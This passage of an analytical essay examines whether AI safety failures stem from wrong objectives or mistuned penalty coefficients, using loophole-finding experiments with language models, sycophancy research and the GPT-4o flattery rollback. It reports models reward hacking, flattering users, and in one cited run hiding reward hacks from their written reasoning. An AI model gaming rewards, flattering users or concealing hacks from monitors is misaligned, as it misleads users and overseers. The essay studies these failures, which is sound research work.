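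A defender can best challenge the theorem's assumption that the written objective completely ignores the omitted attributes. Many safety methods, including side-effect and KL penalties, add a term meant to protect things nobody has listed, and the theorem doesn't cover such objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system can hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, a suitably chosen proxy yields only real gains.

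The recommender shows how much this matters. Add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared changes in all four scores. Revenue and quality then end at a common value x, and diversity and well-being at a common value y, with

$$\frac{x}{y}=\frac{1+2\lambda}{14\lambda}$$

At λ = 1/12 this ratio is 1, so perfect optimisation ends at the best possible state, worth 20. With any λ above 1/96, it ends at a state worth more than the starting 16, though only barely more when λ is very large. This family therefore works over a wide range of λ if the standard is improving on the start.

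But the penalty requires a measurement of changes in well-being, which the designers lacked. A penalty based on only the other three scores would give the system no reason to preserve well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This shows how training pressure on what a model writes can hide a fault without removing it, although the result comes from one setting rather than a sweep.

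A defender could also deny that the attributes compete. If better content raised both revenue and well-being, optimisation would not lower well-being, at least until such improvements ran out. Or the defender could deny that training ever finishes. If the recommender moves evenly from its starting state to the 1 : 1 optimum, it passes through the state worth 20, and a developer who stopped it there would do very well. The objective would still count as wrong, because it is judged under perfect optimisation, but the method could be useful in practice.

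Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar approach, in which the designers regularly rewrite the objective around the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. They prove that this improves outcomes as long as the system doesn't waste resources and some attributes still matter more than others. But this makes the designers' repeated judgement part of the method.

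Faults other than omission can also ruin an objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Reaching the goal earns M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The stepping stone mistakenly gives M/20 for as long as the agent stays there. This yields a higher average reward, so the best policy under the proxy never goes on to the goal. Critics can use this example to show that a small error can have severe consequences. But if the mistaken reward has its own coefficient, setting that coefficient to zero fixes the problem, which means the fault was in the tuning.

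### Who found the good setting?

The developer who stops the recommender at 20 can't learn when to stop from the written objective. With equal weights, that objective rises from 2 at the start to 10 at the best state, and it keeps rising to 14.14 even though true value has begun to fall. To find the stopping point, the developer has to look at diversity and well-being. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for their tomato-watering robot.

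Critics conclude that a success of this kind is evidence for the intended goal, not the method. As an extreme case, suppose someone generated a million policies at random, scored each by the intended goal and kept the best one. That policy might be good, but nobody would credit the random generator.

This goes too far for an ordinary sweep. If only one random policy in a million is good, six random policies have about a six-in-a-million chance of including a good one. So when a sweep over six coefficients contains a good policy, training must have produced most of the improvement over random policies, and measuring the goal only identified which policy was good. The critics are still right that someone had to identify it. A developer who can't measure the goal may have a good policy among the six and not know which it is, unless some other signal can stand in for the goal.

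### When tuning lowers the standard

Suppose a team instead lowers a safety coefficient because the model isn't useful enough. In the earlier example with three actions and an accurate meter, the agent takes the careful action A when λ = 3. At λ = 0.5, A scores 7.5 and the destructive action B scores 8, so the agent switches to B and does four times as much harm. The team's notes would record only that λ went from 3 to 0.5. If the team had written the requirement as a limit on harm, the same change would have meant raising the limit from 1 to 4, and someone would probably have objected.

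Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties on grounds of accountability. For example, a developer might require a language model to give no unsafe answers and train it with a penalty for them. The model may still give a few because doing so makes it slightly more helpful, though nobody decided to allow that tradeoff. Or a team might require a classifier to treat two groups equally, accept a small gap between them for the sake of accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. Other people can check and dispute a stated limit, but a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the formula.

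The argument is convincing about how teams can mislead themselves and others. It doesn't show that the objective is wrong, and a defender can answer much of it by reporting the level of safety reached at each coefficient and comparing it with a standard set beforehand. Ramirez and colleagues also restrict their case to requirements that are not negotiable, and accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. (Their separate objection, that in some problems no fixed penalty gives the wanted solution, applies even to a team that reports everything.)

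A limit also doesn't correct a bad measurement. With the faulty meter, B has a measured harm of 0.5, so it satisfies a limit of 1, and it has a higher task value than A. The agent would choose B, and the team could truthfully report that it had met its safety requirement.

### Loopholes at every penalty

If harmful behaviour never incurs the penalty, a larger penalty shouldn't prevent it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran a sweep that seems to bear this out. They built 72 simulated rule systems: 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that were later closed by amendment, 20 were invented systems with planted loopholes, and 20 were the invented ones retold in fictional worlds. In the historical systems, they removed the amendments and checked whether a model would rediscover the loopholes.

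In each system, a language model reads the rules and a list of what earns or loses points, then writes a plan. A second model predicts the plan's outcome and scores it. The first model writes six plans a round for ten rounds and learns from the results. After each round, a new rule is added to forbid each loophole that worked. In the airline system, a traveller earns a point for each dollar saved and fifty for arriving. One plan was to consider tickets to a more distant city and leave at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. The model's plans in this system matched nine of the ten real amendments. Across the historical systems, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes, a share that Liu and colleagues call recall.

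In the sweep, λ multiplied only the negative points, such as the 10 a user loses when a social network removes a post or the 100 for a suspended account. The sweep tested λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 on all 32 historical systems. Higher values delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat, and the model still found most of the loopholes at 20.

Critics have a natural explanation, which is that a good loophole follows the letter of the rules and so incurs no penalty, even when the penalties are multiplied by 20. Rescaling the points can't fix this because the points don't capture the purpose of the rules.

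The way Liu and colleagues calculated rewards suggests a less interesting explanation. They didn't train the model on the points themselves. A plan that broke one of the added rules earned zero, and any other valid plan earned

$$R=\eta+q$$

where η is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, and q is the plan's rank within its group, scaled from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the group's average reward. A valid plan's reward before that subtraction is therefore always between 0.5 and 2, whether penalties cost the plan 10 points or 2,000.

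Suppose one plan gains 150 points and incurs a penalty of 10, while another gains 90 and incurs none. The first ranks higher only when λ is below 6. Raising λ from 0.1 to 5, or from 7 to 20, therefore makes no difference to training unless it affects which plan beats the previous best. If all six plans in a group avoid penalties, or all incur the same one, λ never changes their order. A twentyfold increase in the penalty may thus have changed the training signal by much less. It probably had some effect, since high values of λ delayed the first loophole, but counting how often the ranks changed would show how much.

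The starting model also limits what the sweep can show. Without training, it found 53.75% of the historical loopholes with the same budget of 60 plans, and 42.81% when it was also shown the growing list of new rules. So the model could already find more than half of the loopholes before training, and ten rounds gave it little time to unlearn them. It may have already known some of them, because the historical cases are publicly documented. In the fictional systems, the untrained model found more loopholes than the trained one (60.60% against 52.10%).

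Recall is also an awkward measure here because it counts every loophole the model found during a run, including any it later abandoned. A penalty could therefore teach the model to stop using loopholes without changing recall.

The other defences have similar problems. Liu and colleagues tested several on three of the historical systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, where average recall without a defence was 0.70. The strongest defence, which lowered it to 0.57, was a lower sampling temperature rather than a penalty. A lower temperature makes the model's plans less varied and so restricts the search. KL penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.5 gave recall between 0.67 and 0.73, with no clear trend. One would expect this if the base policy already contains knowledge of the loopholes, since a KL penalty only keeps the model close to that policy. The recall figures for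 each system come in steps of 0.1, which suggests ten amendments per system. If so, the model found 17 of 30 loopholes at the lower temperature, instead of 21. For the insider-trading rules alone, recall moved between 0.3 and 0.6 as β changed, so a difference of four loopholes could easily be luck.

A longer experiment is better evidence for the critics, because it added new rules instead of rescaling old penalties. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five systems. In most of them, the model kept finding loopholes long after its scores had peaked. In the drug-patent system, it found 64 loopholes and accumulated 58 added rules. Many of the new rules blocked a visible feature of a plan but left its mechanism intact, so the model could reword the plan and keep using the mechanism. By the last round, however, the rules in four of the five systems had stopped the loopholes by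 rejecting every plan the model wrote.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real damage, because the simulator simplifies how people exploit and repair rules. The model that matched plans to amendments agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 pairs, but it could miss fine legal distinctions, and the amendments cover only loopholes that regulators noticed. They tested open-weight models, not closed frontier ones. They also say that standard defences were insufficient in this set-up, but that this doesn't show that no defence can work. A stronger test of the penalties would train on the points themselves and compare how often the final model proposes loopholes at each λ.

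## The case that settings and method cannot be judged apart

A third view rejects the assumption, shared by defenders and critics, that either the settings or the objective must be to blame for a bad result. On this view, a training run tests a combination of a written objective with particular coefficients, an optimiser with its own settings, a base policy, data, code and a way of measuring the outcome. If the combination behaves badly, its parts didn't suit one another, and "the objective failed" and "the tuning failed" describe the same event. In the loophole experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, raising the penalty may have done little because good loopholes incur no penalty, or because the code converted points into ranks, which weakened the effect of the change. Their sweep can't distinguish between these explanations.

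### Duhem, Quine and the missing planet

The argument comes from the philosophy of physics. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, they also have to make other assumptions, such as assumptions about how their instruments work. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

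Kyle Stanford recounts Duhem's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Newton's followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem argued that this refuted the theory as a whole but not necessarily the claim that light is made of particles, since physicists could have kept that claim and changed their assumptions about how matter acts on the particles.

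Astronomers faced the same choice twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit. The Uranus error was like a tuning failure and the Mercury error was like a wrong objective, but astronomers could not have told which was which from the errors alone.

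The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that this shows only that keeping the belief is possible, not that it is reasonable. Stanford objects on Quine's behalf that our standards of what is reasonable are themselves beliefs we could revise. That may be right, but Laudan's distinction is more useful to someone deciding whether to try another λ, because blaming the tuning is always possible but may not be reasonable.

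### When the tuning is part of the method

A formula containing λ can't produce any behaviour until someone chooses a value for λ, whether by guesswork, a grid search or a rule. An experiment therefore always tests the formula together with a way of choosing λ.

Cooper and colleagues illustrated hyperparameter deception with a comparison in which Adam first did worse than SGD and then matched it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) returns to that comparison and concludes that the two experimental designs can't both be valid, because their results contradict each other. On the package view the results are consistent, because one design tested Adam with ε left at its default and the other tested Adam with ε tuned, and these are different methods. This distinction also fits how people use optimisers, since most never change ε.

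Parts of the package that nobody meant to test can matter too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers trained a small model on different weightings of three reward terms. One weighting scored only the model's predictions and ignored its actual answer, so they expected little effect. Sycophancy fell nearly as much as with the full reward. They suspect the prompt, which told the model that it would earn a reward for answers more common than expected. If so, part of what looked like an effect of the objective came from the wording of the instructions. (They ran each weighting only once, so it could also be luck.)

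Researchers can still locate a fault, because Duhem's argument is about what one failed prediction shows, and they can run more than one experiment. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI assistants, describes an assistant that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The real cause was a large, unnecessary matrix, and once it was replaced, the method beat the baseline by a significant margin. The guide advises changing exactly one thing per experiment. Gundersen and Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, compiled a long list of design choices that can lead to false findings, partly to help researchers work out why an attempt to reproduce a result has failed.

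Changing one thing at a time works less well when the parts interact. The largest penalties that Nguyen and colleagues tried made the gradients explode or vanish. A lower penalty would have avoided this, and perhaps a steadier optimiser would have too. If both remedies worked, it would be arbitrary to name one of them as the cause. But either remedy would show that the family of objectives works in some range of settings, so the objective isn't wrong.

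### A coefficient that can absorb any failure

There is a stronger argument for the package view, and it needs no messy experiments. Let s be a situation, including what the agent does in it. Let r(s) be the task reward and g(s) the safety term, and let R(s) be the reward that would capture the intended goal perfectly. Nothing in the word "coefficient" requires λ to be the same everywhere. If it may depend on the situation, choose

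$$\lambda(s)=\frac{R(s)-r(s)}{g(s)}$$

and then

$$r(s)+\lambda(s)\,g(s)=R(s)\quad\text{wherever } g(s)\neq 0.$$

Any written objective with a nonzero safety term, however bad, matches the right objective at some setting, so every wrong objective of this kind counts as a tuning failure.

In the earlier example with three actions and a faulty meter, no single penalty coefficient makes the agent choose the careful action A, which scores 8 − λ, over the destructive action B, because the meter registers only 0.5 of B's 4 units of harm. But if the coefficient for B is eight times the coefficient for A, B scores 10 − 0.5 × 8λ = 10 − 4λ, as it would with an accurate meter, and the agent again chooses A when λ is between 2/3 and 8.

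To choose the number eight, the designers must know that B does 4 units of harm when the meter reads 0.5, and if they know that, they could have corrected the meter. The general formula has the same problem because R(s) appears on its right-hand side. The "setting" contains the whole intended goal, so finding it means solving the original problem of writing down what the designers want.

A critic can therefore accept the mathematics and ask the defender to fix the family and its range in advance. The table shows, for both the faulty meter and a meter that misses B's damage completely, whether any coefficients lead the agent to choose A.

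| Permitted coefficients | Meter reads 0.5 for B | Meter reads 0 for B |
|---|---|---|
| One λ for all actions, zero or above | no | no |
| A separate λ for each action, zero or above | yes | no |
| A separate λ for each action, any sign | yes | yes |

In the bottom right cell, B scores 10 whatever its coefficient, so A wins only if its coefficient is below −2, which means rewarding the agent for the harm that A does. Few people would call that tuning a safety penalty. Each cell has a definite answer, and the answers differ only because each cell addresses a different question. Two researchers who disagree about whether "the penalty" works may be thinking of different rows.

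Coefficients that vary with the situation can be perfectly respectable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive one for prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They want to keep as close as possible to the usual result of RLHF, but without making the model endorse false beliefs more often than the base policy does. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief in prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is r(x, y) − λ(x)A(x, y), with

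$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\,\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty (the paper's β is the inverse of this), m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. In the earlier flattery example, the penalty λ is exactly 1 at every β. This equals the reward for flattery, so λ cancels that reward and the model goes back to flattering half the time.

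This λ(x) can change the reward only in limited ways. It lowers the reward of all endorsing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it never changes their order, and it follows from a rule that anyone can check before training. It needs a reliable detector of endorsement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy one may teach the model to exploit its errors. They also expect a separate coefficient for every prompt to take too much computing time and perhaps to generalise poorly. Their practical version uses one λ for all false-belief prompts, which keeps endorsement down only on average.

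### Adjustments that predict and adjustments that absorb

Fixing the family of settings in advance settles whether the method works within that family. If it fails, the researcher will often propose a larger family. Sometimes this is right, as when astronomers explained Uranus's irregular orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, instead of abandoning Newton's theory of gravity. But researchers still lack a way to tell good revisions from bad ones.

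In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) describes scientists as defending a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. He illustrates this with an imaginary planet that disobeys Newton's laws. A Newtonian suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. Each explanation protects Newton's laws, but it also gives astronomers something new to look for. Lakatos calls a series of adjustments *progressive* if each one predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. He calls it *degenerating* if the adjustments only explain away failures after the event.

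He also gives a real case that should encourage defenders of a struggling method. In 1815, the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving their methods of purification, which was useful in itself, but the number stayed the same. In 1860, the chemist Stas declared the idea baseless. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out only after 1910 that elements can come in forms that no chemical method separates, and that the samples had therefore been mixtures.

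Some defences of tuning are progressive in this sense. Kim and colleagues explained the loss of refusals after fine-tuning by saying that large training steps remove a fragile behaviour. That explanation implied that averaging the parameters over time should protect refusals, and it did. A defender who responds to every bad jailbreak figure by suggesting a lower learning rate, and predicts nothing else, has only explained the failure away. A λ(s) fitted after the event is worse, since it could have fitted any result. But a λ(x) calculated by a stated rule makes predictions about prompts that nobody has tried yet, and those predictions could be wrong.

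Lakatos's test has no deadline, which is awkward for anyone responsible for a product. He thought that an experiment looks decisive only in hindsight, sometimes decades later, and Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* that he allowed degenerating programmes to recover. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a standard for the evidence it already has, which is closer to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks for with her severe tests.

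### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI got such a decision wrong. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That sounds like a tuning failure, although long-term satisfaction is also a different thing to measure. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed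 that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. The user trial was particularly weak protection because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the trial.

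OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. This suggests that the sycophancy came from the combination, which fits the package view. But if nobody measured sycophancy, testing the changes separately could not have shown whether one of them caused it alone.

The weights could be at fault, since the primary signal had kept flattery down before. A smaller weight on thumbs ratings, or a larger one on the primary signal, might have kept it down again. Another explanation is that approval is the wrong thing to reward. On this view, users sometimes approve of flattery, so any weight large enough to matter will produce some. The rollback doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removed all the changes at once.

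A sweep over the weight on the thumbs signal could have shown whether OpenAI chose the wrong weights or was wrong to reward approval in this way. OpenAI would have had to train with several weights, from zero upwards, while holding the starting model, the data and the primary reward fixed. It would also have needed a measure of flattery that doesn't depend on users' approval, and a standard for the benefit that the signal was meant to bring, because otherwise a weight of zero would pass simply by adding no flattery. If some weight brought the benefit without extra flattery, the weights were wrong. If none did, rewarding approval in this way was wrong. Repeating the sweep for all four combinations of the memory and data changes, each on or off, would also have tested the package view, on which the answer may differ between combinations.

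### Later evidence on rewarding approval

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran something close to the basic sweep in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on that score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

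| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the model learned to say goodbye. At a weight of 0.3, it sometimes did so at every turn of a conversation that the user hadn't ended. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, and they concluded that a simple sweep over the weights effectively limits the problem. But at 0.1 the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The lower weight seems to have produced a milder case of the same fault. Whether 0.1 counts as a working setting depends on a standard they didn't set beforehand, and they measured cheerfulness, not agreement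 with false claims. They suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is high, which amounts to a coefficient that depends on the situation.

Approval favours flattery on some prompts but not others, so a single weight on approval is an imprecise way to control sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues compared how public reward models scored agreeing with a user's wrong answer and correcting it. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they didn't test this.

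Some newer data fit the conjecture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favoured agreement only weakly overall. But when a prompt contained an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, the figure was −2.3 points. The collections differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. The paper also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with no change to the models' training. That makes OpenAI's suspicion of memory more plausible.

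The fault can also come from earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. On every benchmark, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in GPT-4o, because that model became noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next, and something OpenAI changed must have caused the increase. But they do show a limit of the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived. Their λ(x) only stops a model from becoming more sycophantic than its base policy, so a model that starts out sycophantic can meet the requirement exactly and still flatter its users.

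## Whether any setting works

Defenders and critics of a safety method disagree about whether its working range is empty, meaning that no coefficient makes it work. The range can be empty because the meter is faulty, as in the earlier example where the sensor missed most of the damage, but it can also be empty when the meter is perfect.

Suppose the designers want as much task value as possible with harm of at most 5, and the sensor registers all harm correctly. The agent picks the action with the highest task value minus λ times harm.

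| Action | Task value | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5λ |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designers want A, since B breaks the limit and doing nothing is useless. A beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.8, and it beats B only when λ is above 1.2, so no value of λ makes the agent choose A. The agent chooses B when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1. A sweep would show the familiar jump from harm to inaction, and a finer sweep would only locate the jump more precisely. If the designers instead tell the agent to choose the most valuable action with harm of at most 5, it chooses A.

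### Why weighted sums miss some compromises

On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and task value on the vertical axis, doing nothing is at the bottom left, B is at the top right, and A is between them. Points with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope λ, and higher lines have higher scores, so the best action is on the highest line that passes through an available action. No λ makes A the best action, because A lies below the straight line from doing nothing to B. At a harm of 5, that line has a height of 5, but A's task value is only 4. If A's task value were 6, A would be above the line, and any λ between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it.

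With many actions, the best available trade-offs form a curve. A string stretched tightly over the top of the curve would trace its *convex envelope*. Maximizing a weighted sum can find only the points where the curve touches this envelope. Where the curve sags below it, changing the weights makes the solution jump from one side of the sag to the other.

The string also represents something an agent could do. Tossing a coin between B and doing nothing gives an average task value of 5 and an average harm of 5, which is better than A on average. Designers who care only about averages might therefore prefer the coin toss. But half the time it does 10 units of harm, so designers who want every action to respect the limit still need A. (Even designers who like the coin toss would have trouble getting it from a penalty. Only λ = 1 permits it, and at that value every mixture of B and doing nothing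 scores the same.)

Suppose the designers change the formula slightly, so that the penalty applies only to harm above 5. A then scores 4, B scores 10 − 5λ, and the agent picks A at every λ above 1.2. The original family still has an empty working range, so its objective is wrong by definition, but the designers don't have to abandon penalties or buy a new sensor.

### A proof and a narrow target

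Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example of the same problem, in which the goal is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here cos x can represent lost performance and sin x harm, so raising x improves performance but does more harm. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, about 0.52, where the harm is exactly 0.5.

With a fixed penalty c, the problem becomes minimising

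$$P_c(x)=\cos x+c\,\sin x,\qquad P_c''(x)=-\cos x-c\,\sin x<0.$$

The second derivative is negative between the two ends, so the lowest point must be at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the harm is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no harm and performance is as bad as possible. No fixed penalty leads to π/6, however good the optimiser is.

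This can't happen if the performance loss and the harm are both convex, which means that a straight line between two points on either graph never passes below the graph. Under mild conditions, the wanted solution is then an optimum for some fixed coefficient. Neural network training is not convex, so it lacks this guarantee. A particular network may still have no sag at the trade-off the designers want, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking would require knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, and so solving the original problem.

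Their classification experiment, in which all 20 fixed coefficients missed a 70% target, probably has no such sag. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half in each class, so raising the average probability of one class to 70% necessarily reduced accuracy. When the coefficient was adjusted automatically, the successful runs all ended with a value of about 1.83. The fixed sweep probably missed the target because the working range was narrow and fell between two neighboring values in the sweep, 1 and 2.15. Interpolating between the results at those values suggests that a fixed coefficient within about 0.05 of 1.83 would have landed within a percentage point of the target.

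The result also depends on the standard. The run at 2.15 reached 74% accuracy, which met the stated requirement of at least 70%. A team that needed only 70% would have called it a success.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a digit-recognition network with at most half of its weights active. They tried a very low and a very high penalty, then repeatedly tested a value between the best two so far. They needed seven training runs to get within a percentage point of the target. A good coefficient did exist here, as the defenders argue, but finding it took many training runs, which is the critics' objection.

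### Letting the coefficient move

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly and using a method designed for limits. Their main example is the *Lagrangian method*, which they used for the self-adjusting coefficient in the classification experiment. Let f be the performance loss, g the harm and ε the limit. The coefficient λ usually starts at zero, and each round of training has two steps:

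$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(g(x)-\varepsilon)\}$$

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\nabla\big(f(x)+\lambda\,g(x)\big)$$

The first step raises λ if the harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the harm is below the limit. For example, if the harm is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 and η is 0.3, λ rises by 0.12. The second step is an ordinary training step with the new penalty, where α is the learning rate. Setting η to zero would keep λ at its starting value, which is the fixed-penalty method. Updating λ added about 5% to the training time in the classification experiment and less than 2% in the digit experiment.

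This basic version fails on the cosine example. When the limit is 0.5, the correct final value of λ is about 0.58, but at that value the desired solution is at the top of the arch, and any small error sends x sliding towards one end. The coefficient reacts too late, so x either swings back and forth or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by *damping*, which makes the coefficient respond more sharply to the current violation. This is equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which turns the top of the arch into a valley. With damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

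The final coefficient still wouldn't work as a fixed penalty, because a new run with λ fixed at 0.58 would end at π/2. So an adaptive method's success doesn't show that a fixed coefficient would have succeeded too. The 1.83 from the classification experiment could probably be reused, but someone would have to train with it to be sure.

Ramirez and colleagues allow penalties for softer preferences and accept several practical objections to training with limits. Fixed penalties fit easily into existing training code and often give adequate results. Training with limits can oscillate or diverge, and damping adds more settings. A model may also meet a limit on the training data but break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same trouble with new data and with non-convex problems, and that adequate results aren't enough when a requirement is non-negotiable.

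These replies are reasonable, but a developer who switches to limits may still have a lot of tuning to do. The advantage is that most of this tuning concerns how well training solves the problem, while the limit stays fixed. A coefficient that never stops growing is also a useful warning, because it often means that the model can't meet the limit at all.

### The dispute over multi-task learning

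Researchers who train one network to do several tasks have had a similar argument. The traditional approach minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Because the tasks may compete for the network's capacity, other researchers have designed specialised optimisers, such as PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Many papers reported that such methods beat weighted sums.

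In 2022, two groups reported that specialised multi-task optimisers did no better than simpler methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses with equal weights and used standard ways of preventing overfitting. No specialised optimiser consistently did better than this, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. The group suggests that specialised optimisers had looked good partly because they also reduce overfitting.

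In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights instead. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. This traced a trade-off curve between the two languages, and the results of every specialised optimiser fell on it. In most runs, the task weights these optimisers assigned hardly changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

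Xin and colleagues also found a likely source of the earlier claims. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. When they simulated many such searches with different starting rates, the best result varied six to seven times as much across searches as across seeds. A new method can therefore seem to win because its three learning rates happened to suit it better.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) supported critics of weighted sums by proving that a best trade-off may not be the optimum for any set of weights. (A trade-off counts as best if no task can improve without another getting worse.) The proof covers linear networks in which all tasks share one layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own optimum at once, and any positive weights will find that solution.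 If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete. The possible results form several curved surfaces, and a balanced compromise can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet. No set of weights reaches that compromise, just as no λ reaches A.

Both results can be right. Xin and colleagues tested whether specialised optimisers could get beyond the curve that a sweep traces, while Hu and colleagues proved that a sweep can miss points. The specialised optimisers may miss the same points if they behave like fixed weights. The theorem is also less relevant to wide networks, but width can't fully explain the translation results, because the two languages did compete.

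The number of tasks may matter as well. When two tasks share a single linear unit, their scores trace an ellipse as the unit's direction turns. An ellipse bulges outwards, so weighted sums can reach every best trade-off on it. The valleys in Hu and colleagues' setting therefore need at least three tasks, and each of Xin and colleagues' translation experiments had two. Translation models are not linear, so this is only a hint, but a sweep between two goals could look reassuring and still be a poor guide to what happens with three or more.

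Hu and colleagues also ran tests on real data, where some specialised optimisers found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not. They suggest randomising between solutions as a remedy, but this has the same drawback as the coin toss if every single case has to be acceptable.

### Three goals for one language model

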